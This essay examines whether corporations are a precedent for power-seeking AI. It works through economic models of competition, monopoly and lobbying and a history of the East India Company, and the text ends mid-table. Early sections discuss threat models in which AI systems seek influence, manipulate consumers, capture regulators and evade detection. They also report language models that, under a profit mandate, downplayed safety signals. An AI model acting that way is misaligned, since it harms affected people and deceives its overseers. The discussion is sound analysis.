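# Corporations as a historical precedent for power-seeking AI: what competition and monopoly did to corporate behaviour

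## What the comparison between corporations and misaligned AI claims

Writers on artificial intelligence often cite the profit-driven corporation as an early example of what they fear from AI, a powerful artificial agent whose goal diverges from human welfare. They usually add that competition made corporations this way by rewarding firms that grabbed power and ruining firms that held back. Other writers blame monopoly. These claims are partly about history, so historical evidence can count against them. Checking them requires some terms from company law and AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it.

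### The corporation

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its members, that can own property, make contracts and outlive the people who run it. Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in 1793, described a corporation as many individuals united in one body with "perpetual succession under an artificial form". The science fiction writer Charles Stross quotes this passage in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018).

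Most large business corporations also have joint stock and limited liability. In a joint-stock company, investors put money into a common fund and hold shares in it, which they can usually sell without breaking up the business. Limited liability means that shareholders of a failed company lose only what they put in, so when a company does more damage than it can pay for, somebody else bears the rest.

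For a long time merchants needed a charter to set up a corporation. This was a grant from a crown or legislature that created the corporation and listed its powers. Chartered companies of the colonial era, such as the English East India Company, often also received a trading monopoly, and sometimes the right to hold territory and wage war. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let anyone register a company for a fee, and later laws gave shareholders limited liability.

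In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers reviews the American cases and finds that the law does not strictly oblige a corporation to maximise profit, though many people believe it does. In Dodge v. Ford (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and in 2010 a Delaware court held the directors of Craigslist to a similar standard. But courts also presume that directors act in the company's interest, so a board may spend money on employees, neighbours or the climate if it can tie the spending to long-run value for shareholders. That freedom ends once a sale of the company becomes inevitable, when the board must take the best price. The profit goal rests partly on law, partly on custom and partly on the need to stay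 solvent, so a reform that changed one of these might leave the others untouched.

### Optimizers, proxies and power

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, call an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and it covers businesses, universities and governments as well as people and AI systems. Economists also use the word in a narrower sense, for a party that does a task on behalf of another, the principal, and whose interests may differ from the principal's.

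An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well they score on some objective. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose sole objective is to make paperclips and which eventually converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Most real objectives, including profit, are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure.

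Suppose a tannery can treat the waste from each hide for £10 or tip it into the river for £2, and tipping it costs the people downstream £30. Tipping raises the tannery's profit by £8 a hide, because profit excludes the costs downstream, but it leaves everyone taken together £22 worse off. An optimizer that scores actions by profit alone will tip every time, and a more capable one will find more savings of the same sort.

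The £30 is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to a transaction and who get no compensation. It also shows why the term "misalignment" needs to be split in two. Misalignment is a gap between the objective a system pursues and what its owners or the people it affects want. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator, from social alignment, in which it serves everyone it affects. If the tannery's owners want money, the tannery is directly aligned but socially misaligned. A manager who buys up other tanneries for his own glory, at the shareholders' expense, is directly misaligned, because the shareholders are not getting what they asked for.

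Power-seeking means acquiring force, legal privilege, political influence or control of resources because these help with almost any goal. AI researchers call the idea that the same means serve most goals instrumental convergence. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein write in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that an AI agent needs money, energy and computing power whatever it is trying to do, and cannot run without computing power. The argument doesn't depend on the AI being malicious or wanting domination for its own sake.

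### Who drew the comparison, and why

Kuipers thought the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world was very small, and wrote to point out that people already live alongside artificial agents. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and Kuipers argued that a large corporation meets this definition. It stores knowledge in databases and in the skills of its staff, draws inferences through its business procedures, and makes plans. He cited Apple's dismissal of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 as proof that a company can be a distinct agent from even its most powerful member.

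Kuipers then argued that corporations are subject to evolution. They can run out of money, merge or be taken over by other corporations, so the ones that survive are those that accumulate and protect wealth. When politics threatens that wealth, they spend some of it on swaying voters. He concluded by calling for a clearer set of rights and duties for companies.

Two science fiction writers brought the comparison to a much wider audience in December 2017. One of them, Stross, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". He argued that every company must bring in revenue, whatever it makes, because a company that earns nothing goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies usually earn revenue by selling their products, but sometimes they find it easier to influence the rules. Stross had little faith in regulators to prevent this, because some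 come to serve the firms they should govern, which is called political capture, and others act too late. The European rule on cookie notices, for example, arrived in 2011, when websites could already track visitors without cookies. Within weeks of the talk, the economist Brad DeLong passed the argument on to his readers in *Must-Read* (2018).

The other writer, Ted Chiang, made the comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News. Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the earth in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that this machine does what every technology startup wishes it could do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has an absolute monopoly. He wrote that both the machine and the startups lack insight, the capacity to step back and ask whether the present course is a good idea.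 He concluded that the fear of superintelligent AI reflects the business habits of the people who hold it, and that the public should worry about the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon instead.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to that last step in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and future AI systems would both be non-human optimizers, indifferent to values they know people hold. But this similarity cannot show that such AI will never exist, just as fusion in stars doesn't show that fusion power is impossible. Alexander is right about the logic, but his objection doesn't refute what Chiang wrote about companies.

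Kuipers and Chiang, and largely Stross, used the vocabulary of AI to express a worry about companies. *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019 by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is instead about how advanced AI might go wrong, with companies as part of the mechanism. Christiano argues that machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure over short periods, and much worse at pursuing what they care about but cannot measure. Profit is one of his examples. It tracks value to consumers for a while, but as optimization grows stronger, firms raise it mostly by "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". People would notice and correct the measure, until the corrections became too complicated for them.

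Christiano's second scenario concerns patterns that expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats and "companies obsessed with growth". Training could happen to produce AI systems of this kind, and they would be hard to detect because performing well on the training objective is a good way to gain influence.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison from the firm to the whole economy. They argue that an economy that pursues endless growth is misaligned with human wellbeing, and that AI developed within it will take on the same aim. If they are right, the number of competitors in an industry may matter less than the goal they share. Arbel and colleagues use the comparison differently, proposing to place AI agents inside corporations so that there is a legal entity to sue.

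### Three claims that need separating

Discussions of corporations as a precedent tend to mix an existence claim, a selection claim and a remedy claim, any of which can be true even if the others are false.

According to the existence claim, corporations prove that misaligned artificial agents can exist. The claim depends on whether a corporation is an agent in its own right or only a name for people acting together. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman takes the second view in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), arguing that corporations are aggregations of humans and that their decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders. Chiang conceded that corporations do not operate autonomously, and Kuipers conceded that a tiny company is indistinguishable from its founders.

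*The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), offers a partial answer. Companies pay executives and directors in stock options, which gives them the same objective as the organisation they are supposed to restrain. Tracing a decision to a person then does little good if that person judges actions by the same proxy.

The existence claim looks sound on the thin definition of agency, but it establishes less than people sometimes take from it. The familiar charges against corporations, such as pollution and the sale of dangerous products, are mostly failures of social alignment, in which the company did roughly what its owners wanted. Much of the alarm about advanced AI concerns direct misalignment, in which a system pursues something nobody wanted. Corporate history offers some evidence about that too, but it is weaker. The law professor Roberto Tallarita,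 whom Noam Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), calls AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", because investors, like programmers, cannot write down a rule for every situation. Social misalignment doesn't require an unusual cause in AI either. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that language models with an ordinary profit mandate rated ambiguous safety signals as less severe.

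The selection claim is that competition caused corporations to seek power. The relevant evidence is a comparison between firms that faced more competition and firms that faced less. A long list of wicked companies cannot establish the claim, because a permissive charter, a weak state or a greedy founder could have produced every one of them. Of the three claims, this one would matter most for AI if it held, since AI developers compete and training is a kind of selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made an argument about AI systems on this basis.

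The remedy claim is that the methods people have used to restrain corporations would also restrain AI. O'Reilly wants governments to register powerful models, set standards for managing them and require regular disclosure and audits, much as they do with public companies and their accounts. This is somewhat awkward because he draws the lesson from cases where corporate governance failed. He addresses the problem by also calling for a change of objective, from maximising a single goal to pursuing several.

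Arbel and colleagues propose a more elaborate "algorithmic corporation" with human owners and AI managers, which would hold property in its own name and act only through a unique digital certificate. Because a court could take its assets, and the AI managers need those assets to pursue their goals, the threat of damages should deter them even if they care nothing for the law. However, Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that lawmakers did not develop existing law with superintelligent agents in mind, and that such agents may come to write and interpret it. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) distinguishes problems of market incentives from technical ones. Stronger antitrust enforcement and wider duties for directors address market incentives, but a model that confidently makes things up also presents a technical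 problem.

### Competition or monopoly

"Competition" covers two situations. Two bakeries on the same street compete in the market, because they sell the same thing at the same time and a customer who dislikes one can go to the other. Bus companies that bid for the sole right to run a town's buses compete for the market. The bidding may be fierce, but the winner is then protected from rivals. A market with one seller is a monopoly, and a market with one buyer, such as a valley where every farmer must sell to the only sugar mill, is a monopsony. Protection from rivals usually yields rent, which is income above what the firm needs to stay in business.

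According to the competition hypothesis, rivalry drives out scrupulous firms and rewards those that seize power. If a second tannery opens on the river and dumps its waste there while the first does not, it can charge up to £8 less per hide, and the first loses its customers and closes. The industry's conduct gets worse even if nobody's character changes. This is selection pressure, the tendency of an environment to let some kinds of firm survive and spread at the expense of others. The same reasoning applies to power, because a firm that secures a favourable law or a compliant inspector gains an advantage that its rivals must match or compete without. Stross's image of firms that earn or get eaten fits this hypothesis, as does most of Kuipers's evolutionary argument.

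Kuipers saw that selection might also favour responsible firms. Rules of responsible conduct may encode what works best in the long run, in which case short-sighted firms die out, though he expected the process to be slow and very costly. Arbel and colleagues rely on an even more optimistic version, in which badly governed algorithmic corporations waste their resources and disappear, leaving coherent ones that respond to legal penalties. We therefore can't predict much from selection without knowing which behaviour is penalised. If the tannery had to pay the £30, for example, competition would favour the firm that treats its waste.

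According to the monopoly hypothesis, corporations behave badly because they lack rivals. A firm that earns monopoly rent has spare money to hire lobbyists, lawyers or soldiers, and a protected position it wants to keep. A town's only tannery could afford to treat its waste without being undercut by a rival, but it could also afford to lobby the legislature to block a second tannery. Chiang's complaint about market dominance fits this hypothesis. The writer Cory Doctorow described the mechanism at Boing Boing when he discussed Stross's talk. He wrote that users of the early web countered advertisers' tricks with defences such as pop-up blockers, but that after power consolidated in a few winners, Facebook and Google could increasingly use law and regulation to stop competitors and public interest groups from building such defences.

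Some authors argue that competition both produces and restrains power-seeking. Christiano compares training to competitive economies that produce influence-seekers, then says that influence-seeking patterns come to dominate unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them. Both can be true because rivalry can produce ambitious firms and also keep any one of them from winning, but this makes the hypotheses harder to test. Testing is harder still when firms compete to control a whole market, as English merchants did when they fought for a monopoly on the East India trade.

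### Force, political influence and harm to outsiders

Whether competition or monopoly made corporations worse depends on what "worse" means. Force here means violence or the credible threat of it, whether by a company's own soldiers and guards or by government troops acting on its behalf.

Political influence covers lobbying, donations, bribes and less visible ways of shaping what officials do. Stross's example is Ernest Marples, the British transport minister who oversaw deep cuts to the railways in the 1960s while he owned shares in a company that built motorways. The case also shows how hard influence can be to measure, because the effect of the shares on his decisions is only inferred.

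The £30 in the tannery example is harm to outsiders. In practice, this kind of harm can be hard to separate from harm to customers. Stross attributes about one and a quarter million road deaths a year to the car industry and its allies, but many of the dead were drivers who had bought a car, and only some, such as pedestrians, were outsiders in the strict sense.

Harm to outsiders also differs in kind from force and political influence, which are forms of power that a firm can store up and use for new purposes. A firm can poison a river without seeking power, just because polluting costs it nothing. Evidence that competition makes firms pollute more is therefore not yet evidence that it makes them seek power. A dozen small tanneries might pollute the water more than one large tannery would, while having far less political influence and no armed force.

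## What economic theory predicts about competition, monopoly and the pursuit of power

### Market selection

Economists have long argued that competition can fill a market with firms that behave like profit maximisers, even if none of their managers is trying to maximise anything. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that managers cannot foresee the future. A manager who chooses between a safe plan and a risky plan with a higher average return is choosing between two ranges of outcomes, and aiming to maximise profit doesn't determine which he should prefer. The market then eliminates firms that make losses and leaves the profitable ones, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

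Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller planned anything. Similarly, if tanneries must dump their waste to stay in business, the surviving tanneries will be those that dump, though some of their owners may never have considered the effect on the river.

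Milton Friedman defended a stronger version in 1953. He held that firms behave "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns" (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). A firm whose habits happen to match that description gains the resources to expand, while other firms shrink unless they get outside support. In Alchian's earlier account, a firm needs only some profit, which it gets by doing better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if every runner loafs. Selection works only on practices that some firm has already tried, so if every tannery on a river treats its waste, they can all survive until one tries dumping it.

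He also warned against inferring skill from survival. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, by chance alone. Similarly, if an old company seems to have lasted by seizing power, we can't tell whether seizing power helped without knowing how many other companies tried it and failed.

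Friedman's version has a more serious problem. Dutta and Radner proved that in their model strict profit maximisers are certain to fail eventually. A firm's earnings vary at random around an average and add to its capital. The owner decides how much capital to pay out, and the firm fails if none is left. Profit here means the expected total of all payouts, with later ones counting for less. Because each extra pound of capital brings a smaller return than the last, a profit maximiser pays out all capital above some ceiling.

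The firm eventually fails because of the ceiling on its reserves. Suppose the ceiling is £5 million and the firm loses £1 million in three years out of ten. Five bad years in a row would use up the reserves. The probability of that in any given five years is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, but over an unlimited time it is certain to happen. A firm that regularly pays out less than it earns on average can keep building up its reserves, so it has some chance of surviving forever. It can also attract investors if it is productive enough to offer them the going rate of return without maximising profit. After a long time, most of the surviving firms are therefore not profit maximisers.

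The survivors hold on to money that a profit-maximising owner would have taken out. Control of resources is one form of power-seeking, so the result gives some support to Kuipers's claim that lasting corporations are those that accumulate and protect wealth, but none to the idea that they are those that maximise profit. But this outcome may take centuries, and the firms in the model compete only for investors' money and never undercut each other's prices. Nor can anyone take over a cash-rich firm, and Dutta and Radner accept that takeovers might change the result. They also identify one case in which Friedman's argument holds. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, which is closer to being true of software than of tanneries, no investor would put money into anything else.

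In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) removed chance and reached a result more favourable to Friedman. In their basic model, firms grow only from retained earnings, and profit maximisers drive out less profitable firms whose owners are equally patient. The result could fail when they added investors with differing beliefs, because investors who misjudged which firms were profitable sometimes grew richer and kept funding the wrong ones. How closely surviving firms resemble profit maximisers thus depends on how risky the business is, where the money comes from and how fast rivals can copy success.

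### The quiet life

Protection from rivals weakens whatever selection there is. The British economist John Hicks wrote in a 1935 survey of monopoly theory that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He thought monopolists would often not bother to get very close to the maximum profit. A monopolist that could earn 100 with great effort may settle for 90 in comfort without losing business to a competitor.

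A firm protected from competition has slack, which its managers can use as they please. They might take long lunches, pay their workers well and treat the firm's waste, or they might build an empire. If Hicks was right, protected firms should differ from each other more than competing firms do, because their managers' tastes have more influence on what they do. His remark doesn't predict that monopolists will on average be kinder or more aggressive than other firms. It also leaves out shareholders, who may not want to fund their managers' quiet life and can sometimes replace them.

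### Harmful practices that rivals must copy

The case for blaming competition is clearest where a harmful practice cuts costs. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumed that business owners value ethical conduct and, as with most things, spend more on it when they are richer. When competitors adopt the harmful practice, they push prices down. This reduces the scrupulous owner's income, so he is willing to spend less on ethical conduct.

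A hypothetical workshop sells 1,000 pairs of shoes a month at £20 a pair. Each pair costs £15 to make with adult workers and £12 with children. The owner earns £5,000 a month with adults and could earn £8,000 with children, so refusing to hire children on principle costs him £3,000 a month, which he can afford. Then a rival hires children and cuts its price to £16. If the owner matches that price, he earns £1,000 a month with adults or £4,000 with children. Refusing to hire children still costs him £3,000 a month, but now leaves him only £1,000 to live on. If the price drops to £13, he loses £2,000 a month with adults and must hire children or close.

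At a price of £13, a workshop that employs children earns £1,000 a month, down from the £5,000 that workshops earned before any of them employed children. The savings have gone to shoe buyers. Competition has made the whole industry's conduct worse while leaving each firm with less money to spend on pursuing power.

Shleifer does describe a case in which competition spreads political misconduct. A bribe that persuades a customs officer to waive a tariff lowers the importer's costs, so rivals must bribe too or lose their customers. Neither the importer nor the officer has any reason to report the bribe. A bribe for a permit that the firm was already entitled to raises its costs, so the firm has good reason to complain. Even this kind of bribery can spread if senior officials auction off jobs, since only people who mean to collect bribes can afford to bid. In Shleifer's account, competition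 among firms encourages attempts at influence that pay for themselves quickly. The account gives no reason to expect a hard-pressed firm to spend years building influence in a legislature.

Shleifer also argued that moral pressure is more likely to stop these practices at firms that earn rents. He gave the example of Nike, which earns enough from its brand that protesters can shame it out of using child labour. A subcontractor with no rents cannot respond that way. Government bans often fail where enforcement is weak, because every firm wants to cut costs. Shleifer still expected competition to improve ethics in the long run, since it makes societies richer and richer societies will pay more for decent behaviour. That argument rests on a broad association between wealth and ethics, and it gives a subcontractor who may be out of business next year little reason to behave better. The paper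 is a set of illustrations, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how common it is.

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) offers a theoretical reply to Shleifer. It proves that intense competition need not crowd out ethics among suppliers who judge an action by its consequences. In its model, competition leaves the behaviour of profitable suppliers unchanged but may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. This is close to Shleifer's story, in which competition changes the person who was giving up the most for his principles. The two papers disagree about whether the pressure reaches ordinary firms.

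### A law that benefits a whole industry

Political influence works differently, because the firm that pays for a law is often not the only one that gains from it. Suppose a law would add 100 to an industry's profits and cost 30 in lobbying. A monopolist would pay the 30 and gain 70 overall. In an industry of five equal firms, each would gain 20 from the law, so a firm that paid for it alone would lose 10. If all five split the cost, each would pay 6 and come out 14 ahead, but each would do better still if the other four paid, since it would still benefit from the law.

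The economist Mancur Olson made this collective-action problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It is a reason to expect more lobbying from industries with a few large firms than from industries with many small ones. The relative size of the firms also matters. If one of the five had half the market and stood to gain 50, it would pay for the law by itself, and the four smaller firms would benefit without paying. Firms can also set up a trade association and sign pledges that bind only if everybody signs. If any firm refuses, the law fails, so each firm prefers to pay its 6. Such an agreement is easier to reach among five companies than among five thousand farmers.

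Competition can remove even the gain the firms hoped to share. Suppose the law cuts the tax on each of the 100 units the industry sells by £1. If five firms sell identical goods and undercut each other, they will lower the price by £1, and their customers will get the whole benefit. Economists call this loss of a rent through rivalry "rent dissipation". The firms would then gain nothing by lobbying for the tax cut, even through an association, whereas a monopolist could usually keep part of the money.

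The value of a law often depends on how many firms there are, but both arguments assume it is always 100. A legal minimum price, for example, could be worth a great deal to the five firms, because it would stop them from undercutting each other, and nothing to a monopolist, which already sets its own price. Competing firms may therefore have the strongest motive to ask for laws that end competition, even though they are the least able to organise the request.

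Whether a merger raises or lowers spending on lobbying also depends on the kind of favour the firms want. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021), in *Political Power and Market Power*, modelled two firms that lobby a regulator and then compete for customers. The firms can lobby for a rule that helps both of them, such as a tariff on imports, or for private favours, such as a subsidy that helps one at the other's expense. With market size set at 10 and the ease of buying policy at 0.1 in their formulas, a merger raises total spending on the shared rule from about 1.08 to 1.39, because the merged firm can no longer rely on another firm to pay for it. The merger cuts spending on private favours from about 2.79 to 1.39, because each firm had been paying partly to keep the regulator from siding with its rival.

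When Cowgill, Prat and Valletti revised *Political Power and Market Power* (2024), they based the basic model on the shared rule alone and attributed the rise in lobbying to weaker rent dissipation. This prediction fits their data on American mergers. In both versions, the regulator puts some weight on good policy and some on payments from firms, and the model leaves out voters and newspapers.

### A contest for a protected position

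The private favours in that model are a small example of competition for the market. In the extreme case only one firm can win, and it gets a protected position, such as a charter or an exclusive licence. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that the effort people put into winning monopolies is itself a loss to society. He later proposed a simple model of such a contest, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends 30 when its rivals together spend 70 has a 30% chance, and no firm gets a refund, whether it wins or loses.

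Let V be the value of the position, x the spending of one firm and Y the spending of all its rivals together. The firm's expected profit is

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more pound of spending raises its expected winnings by V·Y/(x + Y)². The firm keeps spending until that extra gain is worth exactly one pound, which gives

V·Y = (x + Y)².

If all n firms are alike, they spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Substituting these gives V(n − 1)x = n²x², and therefore

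x = V(n − 1)/n².

Total spending is n times this, or V(n − 1)/n. With V = 100, two rivals spend 25 each and 50 in total, while five rivals spend 16 each and 80 in total. As more firms join, total spending approaches the full value of the prize and uses up almost all of the rent.

| Number of equal firms | Gain to each from a shared law worth 100 | Would a firm pay 30 for the law alone? | Spending per firm in a contest for 100 | Total spending in the contest |
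|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | Yes | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | No | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | No | 9 | 90 |

Competition in the market and competition for the market can therefore have opposite effects. When there are more firms, it is harder for them to buy a law that would benefit them all, but they spend more in total on trying to become the only firm. The claim that "competition makes corporations seek power" is also too vague to test. In the table, going from two rivals to five raises total spending in the contest by 30 but lowers the typical firm's spending by 9. A historian who studied the whole industry could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who studied a single company.

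The zero for a single firm is a little misleading, because a monopolist has a reason to spend once it faces a challenger. Suppose the monopolist would lose 100 if its protection ended, while the challenger would gain only 50 because the two would then share the market. By the same reasoning, the monopolist spends about 22 and the challenger about 11, and the monopolist wins two times out of three. This illustrates the monopoly hypothesis, that the protected firm seeks power more energetically than its rival because it has more to lose than the rival has to gain.

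The algebra in Tullock's model is the same whether firms spend the money on lobbyists or warships, so this is the only model here that bears directly on the use of force, though it is a crude guide. Fighting can destroy part of the prize, and the formula leaves out the losses of people who live in a disputed territory. The model also assumes that the position has a fixed value and that the rivals can't strike a deal, although two firms would be much better off if they agreed to spend 1 each and split the winnings. The total spent also depends on how the winner is chosen. If the biggest spender always won, just two rivals would use up the entire 100 on average.

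### Bargaining with the politician

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of political capture. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Besides subsidies, he argued, an industry wants the state to keep out new entrants. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler treats an industry as a united cartel, so his theory applies best where firms have already solved Olson's collective action problem.

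It also gives the industry all the bargaining power. Fred McChesney reversed this assumption in 1987 by considering politicians who make demands of firms and keep the whole gain. Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, allow any split of bargaining power between these extremes and let market power and political power affect each other over time. They find that each increases the other, but only up to a point.

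The working-paper version, also titled *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021), models two competing firms, one of which, the leader, has better technology. In each period, the leader decides whether to invest in improving its technology further. A politician then decides whether to impose a technical standard that only the leader can meet. If she does, the leader becomes a monopolist for that period and pays her a fixed share of what the protection was worth. If she doesn't, the firms compete and the follower catches up by a step.

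Suppose the leading firm would earn 100 as a monopolist and 60 against its rival, and the politician takes half the value of any protection she gives it. Protection is worth 40, so the leader pays her 20 and keeps 80. If better technology then lets the leader earn 110 alone and 100 against the rival, protection is worth 10 and her payment drops to 5. A firm that is far ahead gains little from political protection, so a politician who thinks about future payments would like the follower to catch up. Once the lead passes a certain size, she withdraws protection, which Foarta and colleagues call managed competition.

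The leading firm anticipates this and stops investing just before it reaches that point. The market settles into a protected monopoly whose technology stagnates, usually at a lower level than a monopolist with guaranteed protection would reach. This reverses Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that firms facing competition have more reason to innovate than monopolists do. Here the firm avoids innovation because it would bring competition back. The problem tends to be worse when the politician is secure in office, because she cares more about future payments.

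Less pressure from the follower can even lead to better technology. Foarta and colleagues also consider a follower that leaves the market for good if the politician shuts it out for too long. A patient politician must then let it compete occasionally, or she will have no protection left to sell. The leader invests more, and technology eventually passes the level that two freely competing firms would reach. The market still ends as a monopoly, and someone who saw only the outcome would probably think the winner had earned its position by being better, even though it had needed political protection along the way.

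If this model is right, firms with a moderate lead should seek political protection most, and the most dominant firms should seek it less. This conflicts with the expectation that political influence rises steadily with market power. But the prediction depends on assuming that there are no voters and that a single politician, who cares only about payments, can sell only the exclusion of a rival. Companies also seek influence for reasons unrelated to rivals. A tannery so far ahead that no competitor could threaten it would still gain by lobbying against a law that made it pay for the damage it caused downstream.

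## The East India Company as a case history

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a London trading venture, and by 1833 it governed about 94 million people in India. It fought off rivals in some decades and held its market securely in others, so its history offers a first check on the models' predictions about competition, monopoly and power.

### The charter and the unlicensed traders

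Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter on 31 December 1600. It gave a group of London merchants the sole right, among English subjects, to trade anywhere between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. Portuguese and Dutch merchants, often armed, traded in the same waters, so the Company faced several competitors in Asia despite its monopoly at home.

Even in London the monopoly was insecure. The crown could cancel the charter at two years' notice, and Bogart's *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (2017) shows that the Stuart kings kept licensing rivals, known as interlopers. James I licensed the first in 1604. In 1617 he chartered a Scottish East India Company, and the English company and another chartered company had to buy out the Scottish company's licence. In the 1630s Charles I held £10,000 of stock in a rival syndicate,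 the Courteen Association, while assuring the Company that the syndicate's ships were only going to explore.

Some interlopers turned to robbery. *Securing the East India Monopoly* (Bogart 2014) quotes an older history's claim that piracy by the 1604 syndicate made the English name "abhorred in the Eastern Seas". The Courteen Association seized several Indian ships on its first voyage, and Indian governments responded by confiscating the Company's goods and imprisoning its agents. A syndicate that planned only one voyage could rob a ship and sail home, but the Company had warehouses and staff on the coast, exposed to retaliation. In these cases competition encouraged violence, because the newcomers could leave the Company to bear the consequences.

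The Company used force as well. Its charter allowed it to seize interlopers' ships and goods. Pettigrew and Van Cleve describe a cheaper method in *Parting Companies*, which the Company used in London. It obtained a court order to hold a suspect ship in port until the owner posted a bond, which he would lose if he broke the monopoly. Many interlopers got through anyway. Between 1686 and 1689, under its governor Josiah Child, the Company fought and lost a war against the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India.

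After the revolution of 1688 put William III on the throne, a new syndicate tried to take over the Company's whole monopoly. In 1690 it raised £180,000 to influence Parliament. In 1695 the House of Commons investigated claims that the Company had spent more than £200,000 to sway the king and members of Parliament. Two years later William needed money for a war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000 at 4% interest, while its rivals offered £2 million at 8% in return for the exclusive right to trade. The rivals won and got their own company in 1698. Robins (2012) records in *The Corporation That Changed the World* that the old company's £100 shares fell to £39.

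This was competition for the market, close to the form Tullock modelled, with both sides spending heavily on politicians. The rivals then struck a deal, which his model rules out. They agreed to merge in 1701 and completed the merger in 1709, after lending the government another £1.2 million interest-free, so England again had a single East India Company.

### Force

For the next three decades the Company was mostly peaceful. According to Bowen's *The Business of Empire*, few of its people had territorial ambitions, and it kept to small trading enclaves at Bombay, Calcutta and Madras.

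Meanwhile Mughal authority was breaking up. From the 1730s provincial governors ruled independently in practice, and rival claimants to the southern provinces looked for soldiers. Joseph Dupleix, who governed the French East India Company's base at Pondicherry, supplied them in return for territory because he thought trade alone could not cover his costs. The English company's officers at Madras joined the fighting because a French empire in India might have shut their company out.

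Shovlin's *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’* describes how the war hurt trade and share prices until both head offices wanted to end it. In talks that began in June 1753, the French proposed that the two companies give up acquiring territory and stay neutral in any future war between their countries. The governors of Madras and Pondicherry signed a provisional treaty, but French and British forces started fighting in North America before anyone in Europe had ratified it.

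The Company soon used the army it had built in the south to conquer Bengal, far to the north-east. In June 1756 Siraj-ud-daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured Calcutta. Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, notes that Calcutta's governor could assemble only 500 soldiers, with rusty muskets for half of them. The Company sent troops from Madras under Robert Clive, who recaptured the town. On 23 June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey with about 3,000 men against 50,000.

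UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* attributes Clive's victory in Bengal mainly to a rainstorm in which the Company's soldiers kept their gunpowder dry. Roos (2020), in *How the East India Company Became the World's Most Powerful Monopoly*, emphasises a secret deal between Clive and Indian bankers, which led most of the nawab's army to stay out of the battle. The deal is the more convincing explanation because the nawab's army outnumbered the Company's by about sixteen to one. It would mean that Clive relied on intrigue as much as force to win Bengal.

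The Company won again at Buxar in 1764. The following year the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Contemporaries expected this to bring in between £2 million and £4 million a year. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered land that yielded more taxes. It defeated the southern state of Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas, its strongest remaining opponents, in 1818. By 1833 it controlled 500,000 square miles and collected £22.7 million a year. *Sahib*, a history of British soldiers in India, puts the number of Indians in the Company's army at just under 200,000 in 1837, when the Company no longer had any trade to protect.

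### Political influence

For most of its first two centuries the Company bought political protection by lending or giving money to the government. Bogart's two studies record many such exchanges, including these:

| Date | What the Company paid or offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1655 | Loan of £50,000 | New charter in 1657 |
| 1676–78 | Loans of £150,000 | The king confirmed the monopoly and stopped lawsuits over prize money |
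| 1681 | Gift of 10,000 guineas, with the promise of another every year | The king rejected a rival company |
| 1697 | Offer of a £500,000 loan | The rivals outbid it |
| 1708 | Share of a £1.2 million interest-free loan | Merger with the rival and a renewed monopoly |
| 1730 | £200,000, and lower interest on the state's debt to it | Monopoly until at least 1769 |
| 1744 | Loan of £1 million at 3% | Monopoly until at least 1780 |

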